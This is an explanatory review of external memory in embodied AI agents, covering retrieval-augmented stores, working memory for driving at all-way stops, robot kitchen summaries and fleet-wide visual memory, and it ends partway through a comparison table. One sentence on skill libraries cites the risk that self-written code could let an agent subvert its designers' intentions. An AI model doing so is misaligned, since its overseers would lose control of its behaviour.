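# External memory and knowledge bases in embodied AI agents

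## What is an external memory, and why would a car or robot need one?

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses the physical world, or a simulation of it, and acts in it through a body such as a car or a robot. Many agents contain a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and usually fixed once the machine is in use. An external memory is a store of records outside those weights. The agent can write to it and read from it while in use, so an event on Monday can influence what the machine does on Friday without retraining the network. The records may be sentences, images, lists of numbers, maps or program code.

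External memory has become more important since developers began using large language models as planners, which choose an agent's next action. Language models are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over between calls, and each call starts with only the same weights and the input the surrounding program supplies. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for describing such agents, therefore places several memory modules around the model.

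Suppose a car is approaching a junction where it braked too late last week and stopped past the line. The lesson might be that parked vans hide the line there, so the car should start braking earlier. Its engineers could add the episode to the training data and adjust the network's weights. They could also put the lesson in the context window, the limited amount of text or image data that a model can take in for one decision. Or the car could save the lesson in an external store and retrieve it by search when it nears the junction.

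### Three places to keep a lesson

| | Weights | Context window | External store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a change | A training run, plus tests that other behaviour survived | Almost nothing, but the model must process the text again at later decisions | One write, plus a search at later decisions |
| Capacity | Large, but everything the model has learned shares it | A fixed limit, with a cost that climbs steeply before it | Disk space and the quality of the search |
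| Inspection | No entry that a person can read | A person can read the whole input | A person can read text and images, but not lists of numbers |
| Deletion | No single entry to remove | Leave the text out next time | Remove the record and whatever the agent derived from it |

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, give three reasons why a network's weights take up new experience slowly. First, the same weights serve many situations, so engineers have to keep each correction small to avoid damaging the network's behavior in other situations. Second, informative outcomes are rare, and a network that has seen thousands of ordinary cases and a handful of unusual ones fits the unusual ones badly. Third, the usual algorithms pass information about a reward back through the preceding decisions only one step at a time. The deep Q-network, a game-playing agent, needed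 more than 200 hours of Atari play to reach scores that a person reaches after two hours. The third reason is specific to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and applies less to a driving model that learns by imitating human drivers. The first two apply to a single late stop whichever way the model learns.

Changing an external store takes far less work than retraining a model, as Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) showed in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model to a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages, with a search component that gave it the most relevant passages for each question. They then asked who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders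 with the 2018 copy. With the copies switched, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Swapping the store was enough to update the answers without any retraining, but the answers depended on the store so heavily that an outdated copy made nearly all of them wrong.

A person can read the store but cannot tell from it alone how the system made a decision. In one of the question sets that Lewis and colleagues used, the system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it must have relied on its weights or on indirect clues. An engineer who reads the record about the late stop can learn what the planner received, but not how much the record influenced the decision to brake.

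Deletion is also more complicated than the table suggests. Removing a record does not change a summary that the agent has already made from it, or the records of later drives on which the planner followed it. In 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* described the modification and deletion of memories as understudied. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) treated addition and deletion as the two basic operations of memory management.

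Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory in brains and machines, that knowledge in weights is available whenever the network runs, with no search, whereas an external store brings search delays, irrelevant records that can mislead the model and an index that somebody has to build. The delay matters for a car that must react within a fraction of a second. One answer is to move knowledge from the store to the weights later. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) does this for a question-answering model, using retrieved evidence to train a separate set of weights so that the model no longer has to search while in use. These weights spoil 21% fewer of the model's previously correct answers than weights trained to mimic a search, but they still spoil some. A car maker could plausibly combine the two approaches, keeping new lessons in a store and training well-tested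 ones into the next version of the network.

### Why not simply give the model a longer input?

Context windows now run to millions of tokens, according to Liang and colleagues. A token is a small unit of input, such as a word fragment or an image patch. Windows this large make it tempting to use a simpler design that gives the planner everything that has happened and lets it pick out what matters.

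Camera images make that expensive. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*, the paper that introduces an agent called AD-Memo, work through a car with four cameras, each delivering 10 images a second at 200 tokens an image:

- 0.4 seconds of history: 4 images × 4 cameras × 200 tokens = 3,200 tokens
- 4 seconds of history: 40 images × 4 cameras × 200 tokens = 32,000 tokens

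The computation needed to process these tokens grows faster than their number because the model's attention operation, which relates the parts of its input to one another, compares every token with every other. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input length, so a history of 3,200 tokens requires about 10 million comparisons and one of 32,000 requires about a billion.

The factor of 100 somewhat overstates the total, because computation in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the length, and a program can reuse some intermediate results from earlier images. These savings are too small to solve the problem. At 8,000 tokens a second, the car produces 28.8 million tokens an hour, and it would need to keep a week of them to look back at the late stop. Keeping one image a second from one camera would cut this to 720,000 tokens an hour. A single trip would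 then fit in the largest context windows, but a week of commuting would not, and the discarded images may include the one that showed the van.

Even when an input fits, a model may overlook part of it. Liang and colleagues report that models tend to attend to the beginning and end of a long input and overlook the middle. *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated village whose 25 characters run on a language model, gives an example of a related problem. When the model answered a question about one character's passions from a summary of all her experiences, it replied vaguely about event planning and a clean café. When a search first picked out the relevant experiences, the model replied more specifically that she liked making people feel welcome and had a Valentine's Day party in mind. This is one anecdote with a model from 2023, and newer models may handle long inputs better.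 For a moving vehicle, the resources needed to process long inputs are a stronger argument for external memory.

### Kinds of memory

Most of the vocabulary comes from psychology. *Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control* (2021) traces the term "episodic memory" to Tulving's 1972 work, where it meant a person's memory of their own experiences. According to *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026), designers of cognitive architectures (programs modelled on theories of human thinking, such as Soar and ACT-R) adopted psychology's distinctions between kinds of memory long before language models existed.

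Working memory is what the agent keeps about the current drive or task, such as a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a bus. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* describes it as a data structure that persists from one model call to the next. The program builds each input from part of this structure, so working memory is not quite the same as the context window. Episodic memory holds records of particular past events, such as a late stop with its date, place and outcome, and persists across drives or tasks. Semantic memory holds general facts or rules, which an agent may draw from many events, such as the fact that wet cobbles lengthen braking distances. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as a routine for parallel parking or loading a dishwasher.

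*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes an agent, built on Soar, that learns words from a human instructor. The agent uses three kinds of memory together. It keeps facts about the world in semantic memory, its own experiences in episodic memory, and rules for carrying out a verb in procedural memory. To recall something, the agent places a cue in a working-memory buffer, and Soar returns the best match, with a preference for recent items.

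Researchers disagree about how to label types of memory. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* classes a language model's weights as procedural memory, but *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) calls them static semantic memory and reserves "procedural" for stored skills. Liang and colleagues drop the procedural category and count knowledge of how to do things as episodic. A reader comparing two systems should therefore check what their records contain before relying on the labels.

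For a car, the more important distinction is between a store of experiences and a knowledge base, which is an external store of general facts or rules such as traffic law. Traffic law is the same for every car in the country, and an engineer can check a stored rule against the published text. But only the car was present at the late stop, so if its record gives the wrong cause, such as a slippery road when the real cause was a hidden line, there may be no second source to correct it. The two stores also change differently. Liang and colleagues use this difference to separate agent memory, which keeps taking in what the agent does and what happens as a result, from ordinary retrieval over a fixed collection of documents.

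The boundary becomes less clear once an agent starts to generalise. Reflexion, an early language agent, reviewed its failed attempts and stored conclusions such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", which *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* classifies as semantic memory. When a model reviews an outcome and writes a lesson about it, the step is called reflection. The stored sentence looks like an entry in a knowledge base, but it rests on one model's reading of a few failures, and the agent may have looked in the wrong place.

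### The read-write loop

Nearly all these systems repeat the same two operations. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write them in a form general enough to cover many designs. Let M(t) stand for the contents of the memory after episode t, with M(0) empty. Let x(t) be the present situation and E(t) the full episode: what the agent sensed, what it did and how things turned out. Then, with slightly simplified symbols:

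c(t) = R(M(t−1), x(t))

M(t) = U(M(t−1), E(t))

The first line describes retrieval. Before the agent acts, R searches the memory from earlier episodes and returns c(t), the records relevant to the present situation. The program adds these records to the model's input. The second line describes writing. After the episode, U takes the old memory and the new episode and produces the new memory. U may store the whole episode, reduce it to a sentence, merge it with an older record or discard it.

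In the late-stop example, U writes a record after the car finishes drive 40. On drives 41 to 46 the car takes other roads, so R finds nothing similar and the record has no effect. On drive 47 the car approaches the junction again. R compares x(47) with each record's key, the part used to decide whether the record is relevant, and returns the lesson about the vans in time for the planner to brake earlier.

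Agents often make this comparison with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts, images or scenes so that similar items lie close together. In a typical version, described by Xiong and colleagues, each record pairs a past task with what the agent did, and the agent retrieves the K records whose tasks are most similar to the current one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them widens.

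Two properties of the loop matter for safety. First, a lesson helps only if U records it correctly and R returns it. Second, E(t) includes actions that c(t) influenced, so earlier records affect what U writes later. Yang and colleagues wrote their notation for software agents that retrieve once at the start of each session. A car passes through many situations in one drive, so it would have to run R repeatedly, on a memory that may not change until the drive ends.

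### Earlier systems

The loop is older than language models. In case-based reasoning, which AI researchers developed from the 1980s onwards, a program looks up a solved problem that resembles the new one, adapts the old solution, checks the result and stores it as a new case. People usually had to decide which features made two cases similar.

Later agents used neural networks to make that decision. Pritzel and colleagues' agent learned to play Atari games with a separate memory for each possible action. A network turned the screen image into an embedding, which the memory stored as a key. With each key it stored a value, an estimate of the score that would follow from taking the action in that situation. To judge an action in a new situation, the agent found the 50 nearest keys in that action's memory and averaged their values, weighting each by 1/(d² + 0.001), where d is the key's distance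 from the new situation's embedding. If only two keys were near, at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.09 and with values of 10 and 2, the closer would get 89% of the weight and the estimate would be about 9.1. After acting, the agent added a new key and value, or moved the old value towards the new estimate if the key already existed. Each memory held up to 500,000 entries, and when it was full the agent overwrote the entry that had least recently been among the nearest keys.

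Pritzel and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games. After 10 million frames, the agent's median score was 54.6% of human level, against 22.4% for the best of the conventional methods, which kept what they had learned in weights alone. By 40 million frames, about 185 hours of play, that conventional method had reached 89.0% and the agent with the store 83.3%. The store therefore helped early in training, when experience was scarce. A car's experience of dangerous events remains scarce however long it drives, but Atari games are very different from traffic, and this memory held only numerical values, without reasons for an action. Later work has tried to add meaning to such memories. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025), for example, uses a language model to enrich the description of each situation.

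The retrieval system of Lewis and colleagues supplied the other half of the present design, a store of plain text that people can read and edit. Their system only read from it, however. The characters in *Generative Agents* also wrote. Each kept a "memory stream" of short sentences about what it had observed, with the time of writing and of last use. The program chose among them by adding up three scores, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

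score = a₁ × recency + a₂ × importance + a₃ × relevance

Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since a record was last used, so a record unused for a week keeps about 43% of its starting value before rescaling. The language model rates each new record's importance from 1 to 10, and relevance is the record's cosine similarity with the present situation. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes that a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 1 in the released program and that most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme. The characters also reflected at intervals and wrote their conclusions back into the stream. The scheme would need changes for a car, because the prompt has the model rate how poignant a memory is, from brushing teeth to a break-up, and a slightly late stop at a quiet junction might well rate as mundane.

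The agent in *Voyager* (2023) explored the game Minecraft and stored skills as programs for tasks such as obtaining an item. It kept these programs in a growing library and could retrieve and combine them to solve new tasks in a Minecraft world it had not seen before. Programs are more reusable than diary entries, but mistakes in them are more dangerous. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* considers writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than writing to episodic or semantic memory, because new code can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. The danger is greater in a kitchen robot, where a faulty program could move an arm, than in Minecraft, where it wastes some game time.

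Driving agents such as DiLu then adopted the pattern, storing past scenes and decisions as records. Yan and colleagues point out that examples from earlier drives do not help the planner keep track of objects and events in the current drive, such as which car reached an all-way stop first.

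## How does an agent keep track of what happened seconds or minutes ago?

At an all-way stop, the car that arrives first normally leaves first. But once two cars are waiting, nothing in view shows which came first, so a car that plans from the last half second of camera images needs a working memory of the approach. That memory rarely has to go back far. Yan and colleagues searched more than a million recorded clips and kept 12,394 in which cars waited at an all-way stop at about the same time. The recording car and another car waited together for five seconds or more in only 2.72% of these clips, and never for more than ten seconds. A robot cleaning a kitchen, by contrast, may have to remember events for a quarter of an hour.

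Designers mostly use one of two forms of working memory. The first is a set of latent vectors, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from earlier images. The network reads them by cross-attention. It turns the current input into a query, compares the query with each stored vector, and averages the vectors, giving the best matches the most weight. The second is a set of short notes that the model writes as it goes along and the surrounding program adds to its later inputs.

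Vectors can hold detail that is hard to put into words. *RoboMME (2026)*, which builds several kinds of memory on the same robot model, lists object appearance, spatial layout and motion among the things that language may not fully capture. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEM* that after letting a cup slip, a robot needs the angle and height of its last grasp. A sentence such as "the grasp failed" leaves both out. A few words are enough, however, to record the arrival order at a junction.

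Both forms take up much less space than the images. At the rates given earlier, ten seconds of images from one camera take up 20,000 tokens. Yan and colleagues' agent, AD-Memo, writes a note of about 15 tokens every 0.4 seconds, so its notes for the same ten seconds take up about 370. The designer chooses how many vectors to use. In *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), raising the number of short-term memory vectors from 2 to 16 increased success on a set of simulated robot tasks from 61.4% to 65.6%, and the gain levelled off at 32. More vectors lengthen the input that the network's attention has to process, so the default design uses only eight short-term and four long-term vectors.

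Notes are easier than latent vectors for people and other programs to use. An engineer can check the note "the left car arrives at the crossing" against the video, and any model that processes English text can take the note as input. A latent vector is useful only to a network that has learned to interpret it.

There is little direct evidence on which form makes a car drive better. Yan and colleagues did not compare AD-Memo with vector memories, because most of those systems have no public training code and the closest one requires at least 20 images, while theirs accepts four. The two forms can also overlap. In *ActMem* (Dong, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a model works out the current subtask from a timestamped history, then passes the internal vectors from that inference to the part that controls movement. The robot succeeded in 68.8% of real-world memory tasks, 10 percentage points more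 than the strongest rival with a memory.

### Memory as vectors

Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2026), in *ELMUR*, give every layer of a network its own small set of memory slots. Each slot holds one vector and the time of its last update. The program cuts the agent's experience into short segments. While the network processes a segment, each layer reads its slots by cross-attention, and at the end the layer uses the segment to compute new vectors for the memory. It stores one of them in an empty slot if there is one. Otherwise it takes the slot that has gone longest without an update and blends old and new:

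new slot = λ × new vector + (1 − λ) × old slot

The designer sets λ, the weight of new information in each update, between 0 and 1. A higher λ favours recent information over old. After k updates, a slot's original content has a weight of (1 − λ)^k. With M slots and segments of L steps, that weight halves about every M × L × ln 2 / (−ln(1 − λ)) steps. For 8 slots, segments of 10 steps and λ = 0.5, it halves about every 80 steps, or 8 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second.

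The network can do much better than that estimate because it computes each new vector partly from the old slot, so it can learn to copy important information forward. Cherepanov and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where a cue at the start indicates which way to turn at the end of a corridor. The agent trained on three segments of 10 steps and then chose correctly every time in corridors of up to a million steps. However, it had only one cue to remember, and little else happened in the corridor.

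Their simulated robot tasks were harder. ELMUR had the best success rate on 21 of 23 tasks, and its overall success rate was about 70% higher than the best earlier method's. On a task that requires returning an object to where it came from, it succeeded 78% of the time, against 42% for the runner-up. When the robot had to recall a colour, it succeeded 89% of the time with three possible colours, 19% with five, which is about chance, and 23% with nine. Cherepanov and colleagues describe performance on these colour tasks as stable as distractors increase, but it fell sharply between three colours and five. Success was nearly perfect when the memory had at least as many slots as there were segments to remember, and dropped sharply when it had fewer. The researchers left out real robots to avoid complications such as delays and safety constraints, so the results do not show how well the memory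 works under those conditions.

Overwriting the oldest slot could be a poor rule at an all-way stop, where the oldest fact may determine who goes next. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) raises a similar objection to methods that let information fade with age, regardless of how useful it is. Its system compresses a long series of images into a memory of limited size, and trains the compression together with the planner. During training, one part of the network extracts an intention from the path the vehicle went on to take, and another learns to predict that intention from the compressed images alone. This is meant to preserve the information useful for deciding whether to stop, yield or proceed.

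### Written notes at a junction

AD-Memo is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes images and text and outputs movements. The version that Yan and colleagues tested makes a decision every 0.4 seconds. Each time, it receives four images covering the last 0.4 seconds, the car's recent path, and the notes it has already written, each with its age. It then writes a short piece of reasoning and a new note, and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. Each note covers the time since the previous one, so together the notes cover the drive without overlap.

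In one example, the note from 5.2 seconds ago records that the left car arrives at the crossing while the agent's own car, the "ego vehicle", has almost arrived. The note from 4.8 seconds ago records that the ego vehicle arrives while the left car stays still. Notes 0.4 seconds apart cannot show which car arrived first when the arrivals are very close, and the test questions treat arrivals within half a second of each other as simultaneous.

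Yan and colleagues needed reference notes to train the model. For the junction clips, a program derived them from each car's measured movements, using six stages from "moving towards the crossing" to "passing the crossing". In supervised training, the model learned to imitate these notes and the human driver's path. It also learned to answer a multiple-choice question, asked at the end of each clip, about the order in which the cars had arrived. The model did not see the question while driving, so it had to record every car that might matter.

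In this setup, the model is trained with accurate reference notes in its input, but once deployed it has to rely on notes it wrote itself. If it misses an arrival, it makes every later decision from an incomplete history, which never happened in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

### Reinforcement learning with recorded drives

The obvious remedy is to let the model practise with its own notes and reward it when it drives well. Doing this in full would require a simulator that shows how the view changes and how other drivers react after each of the model's choices. Yan and colleagues considered the available simulators unsuitable because scenes in the widely used CARLA simulator look too different from real roads, and simulators that reconstruct real scenes can be resource-intensive and inaccurate.

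Yan and colleagues therefore replayed recorded drives. At every step, the model received the real images and the path the human driver had taken, regardless of the path it had planned. But it wrote its own notes and carried them over from step to step. The model went through each clip 12 times, producing 12 different chains of notes from the same images. They call this method Da Capo.

Because the images are fixed, a planned path affects only the reward at its own step, while a note can affect everything that comes after it. For a clip with n driving steps, the credit for the note at step j is

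credit(j) = [r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(n)] / n + 0.5 × q

Here r is the driving reward at a step. It equals −0.2 times the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path, with a minimum of −1. The last term rewards the answer to the final question, where q is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The planned path at step j receives only r(j)/n.

Suppose a clip has four steps and we want to calculate the credit for the third note. In one run, the path is 1 metre off at steps 3 and 4 and the final answer is right, so the credit is (−0.2 − 0.2)/4 + 0.5 = 0.4. In another run, the path is 2 metres off at both steps and the answer is wrong, so the credit is (−0.4 − 0.4)/4 = −0.2. The algorithm subtracts the average credit across all runs from each run's credit, then divides by the standard deviation of the credits, a measure of their spread. With only these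 two runs, the note from the first run would score +1 and the note from the second −1, so training would make notes like the one from the first run more likely.

Rewards from steps 1 and 2 do not count towards the third note, because it could not have influenced them. Yan and colleagues prove that, before the division by the spread, leaving these rewards out removes noise without changing the average direction of learning. When they instead gave every output the reward for the whole clip, the average path error rose from 1.866 to 2.113 metres, and question accuracy fell from 51.66% to 48.16%.

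### Better answers, slightly better paths

The test used 2,479 clips of all-way stops. The table gives the average path error over the 6.4-second plans and the share of plans whose departure time was within 0.7 seconds of the human driver's.

| Training and memory | Questions answered correctly | Average path error | Departure timed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only, no notes | 33.77% | 2.185 m | 38.59% |
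| Supervised only, own notes | 45.99% | 2.121 m | 40.66% |
| Supervised only, reference notes | 89.53% | 1.963 m | 44.66% |
| Full training, no notes | 35.32% | 1.952 m | 43.76% |
| Full training, own notes | 51.66% | 1.866 m | 45.01% |

After full training, notes raised question accuracy by 16 percentage points but reduced the path error by only 9 centimetres, or about 4%. Reinforcement learning without notes had already reduced it by 23 centimetres. The model planned to roll through without stopping about as often with notes (5.26% of plans) as without them (5.21%).

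The test may be part of the explanation. It covers only moments before the human driver stopped, and for much of the approach the right action is to slow down, regardless of who arrived first. The recordings also show that human drivers do not always go in order of arrival. When Yan and colleagues compared the ego vehicle with each of the other cars, it had stopped later in 42.6% of cases but set off later in 66.5%. A model that usually waits would therefore often match the human driver without knowing the order of arrival.

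This was also an open-loop test, meaning that the agent's choices did not affect what it saw next. If it planned to pull out in front of another car, the recording carried on unchanged. The results show that notes help the model reconstruct what happened and plan paths slightly closer to a human driver's, but the test could not measure whether the model would have fewer collisions.

As the third row of the table shows, giving the same model reference notes in place of its own raised its question accuracy from 45.99% to 89.53%. This suggests that the model can use good notes and that most of its errors come from writing poor ones. The reference notes do make the questions rather easy, since both come from the same measured arrival times. Even so, reinforcement learning closed only about 13% of the gap. A larger version of the model, with 8 billion weights instead of 2 billion, reached 52.46%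 after supervised training alone, so some of the poor notes may be due to the smaller model's limited ability to interpret visual input.

The content of the notes also matters. Yan and colleagues tried using the model's past reasoning as its memory, with lines such as "to stop due to the stop sign at the intersection". After supervised training, the model answered 45.41% of questions correctly with this memory, nearly as many as with AD-Memo's notes. Replacing the model's own reasoning with reference reasoning did not improve the result, because even good reasoning text is mostly about the agent's own action and leaves out most other road users.

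The pattern was similar in a broader set of 9,112 difficult driving clips. AD-Memo's notes raised accuracy from 57.43% to 65.51% after full training and reduced the average path error by 2 centimetres. Using past reasoning as memory was slightly worse than using no memory on both measures.

### Giving the notes to another model

To test whether another model could use AD-Memo's notes, Yan and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that had no part in the driving. It answered questions about driving videos from two public collections, using only the last image and the notes. The notes raised its accuracy from 66.63% to 71.65% on one collection and from 62.6% to 67% on the other. With the full videos it scored 75% and 70%, so the notes recovered about 60% of the accuracy it lost by not seeing the earlier images.

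The model that wrote these notes was trained on edited reference notes. For the broader driving clips, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna draft the reference notes, then revise each clip's notes together so that they followed the same car or pedestrian through the sequence instead of describing each image afresh. A model trained on unrevised notes averaged 52 words per note, compared with 17 for the model trained on revised notes, and hardly ever used words such as "continue" or "remain". With its notes, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on the second collection was 60.4%, lower than with no notes.

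In one failure, the unrevised notes for a clip repeated that "the ego vehicle is now stopped". When asked about the colour of the traffic lights, GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly inferred from the repetition that the light was red. The notes did not make clear why the car had stopped, and cars also stop for pedestrians. An engineer checking the notes sentence by sentence against the video could have approved every mention of the stop, so such a check would not have prevented the error.

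### Why a robot keeps different notes

Yan and colleagues argue that cars and household robots need to remember different things. A car's task hardly changes from one minute to the next, but the objects around it come and go, so it needs frequent notes about other road users, such as a pedestrian who was ahead a moment ago and may now be out of sight. When a robot makes tea, the kettle stays where it is while the task moves from grasping a cup to boiling water to pouring, so the robot needs a record of which steps it has finished. There are exceptions in both cases. A speed limit may apply for many minutes after the car passes the sign, and a person may move the robot's cup.

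Torne and colleagues built MEM, a robot memory that combines a running text summary with video from the last few seconds. A high-level part of the model uses the task, the current image and the summary to choose the next subtask, then rewrites the summary. After the robot picks up a bowl, for example, this part adds that action to the summary "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter". A low-level part uses the recent video to turn the subtask into arm movements.

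Torne and colleagues made training summaries by giving a language model the list of subtasks from each recorded episode, marked as successes or failures, and asking it to keep only what the robot would still need. For example, a description of three bowls of different colours could be shortened to "three bowls in the top right cabinet". This keeps the summary short even when the task lasts 15 minutes.

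MEM's video encoder has to run within a few hundred milliseconds. Comparing every patch of every image with every other patch would take n²K² comparisons for K images of n patches each. MEM instead compares patches within each image and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the same patch at earlier times, which takes Kn² + nK² comparisons. For 18 images of 1,000 patches, this reduces the number of comparisons from 324 million to about 18 million. The encoder then passes on only the representation of the current image, which now includes information from the earlier ones. Torne and colleagues used this method for up to 54 seconds of video.

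In tests, real robots using MEM collected ingredients for recipes and cleaned kitchens, with ten attempts per task or recipe. They needed both kinds of memory. Without video, a robot could lose track of how long it had been wiping a surface and carry on indefinitely. Without the summary, it could lose its place in the recipe or leave a cupboard open. In a separate test, a person hid an object in one of four drawers, and a robot with no memory found it 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance. MEM did much better at such tasks, and it matched the model without memory on tasks that mainly require dexterity, such as folding shirts. Its performance on dexterity tasks is encouraging because earlier robots often performed worse with a memory, sometimes because they had learned to repeat their previous actions.

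A simpler written memory, which listed every subtask the high-level part had issued, did significantly worse than the summaries. Human demonstrators usually pick up a bowl at the first attempt, so "pick up bowl" usually appeared only once per demonstration in the training data. A robot that kept dropping the bowl filled its memory with repeats of that line, a pattern it had never encountered in training. Torne (2026), in *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, adds that such a list is not physically accurate, because it records what the robot set out to do, whether or not it succeeded. MEM updates its summary only when something has happened.

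A robot needs to remember a failed attempt if it is to try something else. Because MEM's summary leaves failures out, it relies on recent video to remember them. Torne and colleagues trained it on cases where the robot had grasped a chopstick at the wrong height or pulled a fridge door from the wrong side, followed by a correction. With the failed attempt still in its video memory, the robot learned to change its approach, while a robot without memory trained on the same corrections tended to get stuck. Once the failure is too old to be in the video, however, the robot has no record of it and may repeat the mistake.

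## How does a robot or car remember places and objects over days?

Suppose someone asks a warehouse robot, "Where did you last see the red toolbox?" The robot may have passed it on Tuesday during another job, so a working memory of the current task won't include the sighting. The robot needs a record of the sighting, with a time and position, that a search for "red toolbox" will find. It also has to choose the latest sighting, even if an earlier one was clearer. Even a correct answer may not help the robot fetch the toolbox, because somebody could have moved it on Wednesday.

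### Searching a diary of captions

ReMEmbR, a robot memory system from NVIDIA, answers such questions from short written descriptions, or captions. *Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works before extending it to fleets.

In the memory-building phase, a vision-language model captions each three-second clip of video while the robot works. Another model turns the caption into an embedding. A database stores both, together with the time and the robot's average position during the clip. An hour of video produces 1,200 records.

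In the querying phase, a language model receives the question and tools that search records by text, position or time. It can search for up to three rounds, reading the results of each before deciding what to look for next. It must then return a structured answer, such as a time, a yes or no, or coordinates that the robot can drive to.

A first search for "red toolbox" might return three captions from Monday at a workbench and two from Tuesday at a loading dock. The text search ranks captions by similarity, so the language model has to compare the dates itself. It might then search by position for later captions from the loading dock, to check whether any describe the same spot without a toolbox. It would then return the position stored with the Tuesday sighting, which is where the robot was at the time, so the toolbox could be several metres away.

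ReMEmbR's own benchmark, NaVQA, has 210 questions about seven recordings from a university campus, each 15 to 30 minutes long. A position counts as correct if it is within 15 metres of the right one. When Yammine and colleagues ran ReMEmbR on NaVQA with a small language model, the median position error was 69.1 metres, and the searches found only 22.9% of the clips that annotators had marked as relevant. The recordings are far shorter than the days of experience in the toolbox question.

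### What a caption leaves out

In ReMEmbR, the caption's embedding determines which searches find a record, and the caption's text is all that the language model can read afterwards. Yammine and colleagues give the example of "a forklift in a warehouse", which may be accurate but leaves out whether the forklift is blocking the aisle. Similarly, the caption "a workbench with some tools" could prevent every later search from finding the red toolbox, even if it was clearly visible in the camera footage.

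To test this, they replaced the caption's embedding with one computed from the video itself, using a model that embeds video and text in the same space. With everything else unchanged, the searches found 29.7% of the relevant clips instead of 22.9%, but the median position error rose from 69.1 to 79.4 metres. Finding more of the right clips may not have helped because the language model still had to work out its answers from captions.

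Newer models for captioning and answering did not solve the problem either. With all three components replaced, the share of answers too malformed to score fell from 4.5% to 1.9%, and the median error was 66.6 metres. But the system answered only 81 of 201 yes/no questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, and random guessing would have done better than both.

Industrial ReMEmbR therefore stores vision tokens instead of writing captions in advance. Vision tokens are vectors that a vision-language model's encoder produces from an image and that its language decoder reads to write text. The encoder runs on the robot, and the decoder runs on a server. When a question arrives, the system searches the video embeddings for promising clips, and the decoder reads their stored tokens. The language model can then query a particular clip for details that nobody anticipated when the robot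 recorded it, such as whether there is a red toolbox on the bench.

Yammine and colleagues tested the split on 150 images with three questions each. In all 450 cases, the decoder produced identical text from the stored tokens to what the complete model produced from the image. The stored tokens hold less than the camera captured, because the encoder works from a single image of 192 × 320 pixels per clip. A toolbox across a hall might cover only a few pixels. The robot also stores a compressed version of five larger images, which the server can reconstruct for a person to inspect.

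### Sharing a memory across a fleet

In a fleet, the robot that receives the question doesn't have to be the one that saw the toolbox. Each robot running Industrial ReMEmbR uploads its search embedding, vision tokens, compressed images, position and time to a shared store. The original camera images stay on the robot.

Captioning everything would be expensive at this scale. Yammine and colleagues measured 4.35 seconds of graphics-processor (GPU) time for each of ReMEmbR's captions and 1.25 seconds for a description from stored tokens. They then modelled 100 robots that each write one record every 12 seconds:

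- Captioning every record: 100 ÷ 12 × 4.35 = 36.25 GPUs running constantly
- Describing one record in ten: 100 ÷ 12 × 0.1 × 1.25 = 1.04 GPUs

Most of the saving comes from describing fewer records, and the rest from a faster model. Processing captions in batches would reduce the difference. The system also maintains a live traffic map, which would add about 4.2 GPUs. Storage would grow by 3.9 terabytes a month.

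The robots do more of the processing in this design, and their processors limit how much they can record. The onboard computer that Yammine and colleagues tested takes 11.76 seconds to compute one search embedding. Each record covers three seconds of video, so a robot that writes one every 12 seconds keeps nothing from the other nine. At one metre a second, it would travel nine metres between clips and could pass the toolbox without recording it.

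The traffic map shows what a program can learn from a search embedding alone. The server averages the embeddings of several phrases for a blocked aisle, such as "a warehouse aisle blocked by a pallet", to get a vector p(blocked). It does the same for a clear aisle to get p(clear). It then marks an aisle as blocked if a new clip's embedding v satisfies

v · p(blocked) > v · p(clear)

On 914 simulated images, this rule recognised 73.8% of the blocked aisles and 68.7% of the clear ones. The average, 71.3%, was six percentage points above the best result from captions. A fleet manager could use such a map to suggest detours, but robots would also avoid nearly a third of the clear aisles. Yammine and colleagues attribute the weak signal to the embedding, which averages over the whole scene, including background and lighting. A small object such as a toolbox could be even harder to detect.

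### Captions, images and scene graphs compared

Besides captions and images, many robots use a scene graph, a structured record that lists objects with their positions and links them by relations such as "on" or "inside". A simpler spatial record keeps only each object's latest known place. Each form would preserve something different about the toolbox:

| Form | Example | Most useful for | Main weakness |
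|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | "A red toolbox beside two drills" | Quick search in ordinary language | Omits whatever the captioning model did not mention |
| Image | The camera image, with time and robot position | Details that nobody expected to need | A model has to inspect it again for each new question |
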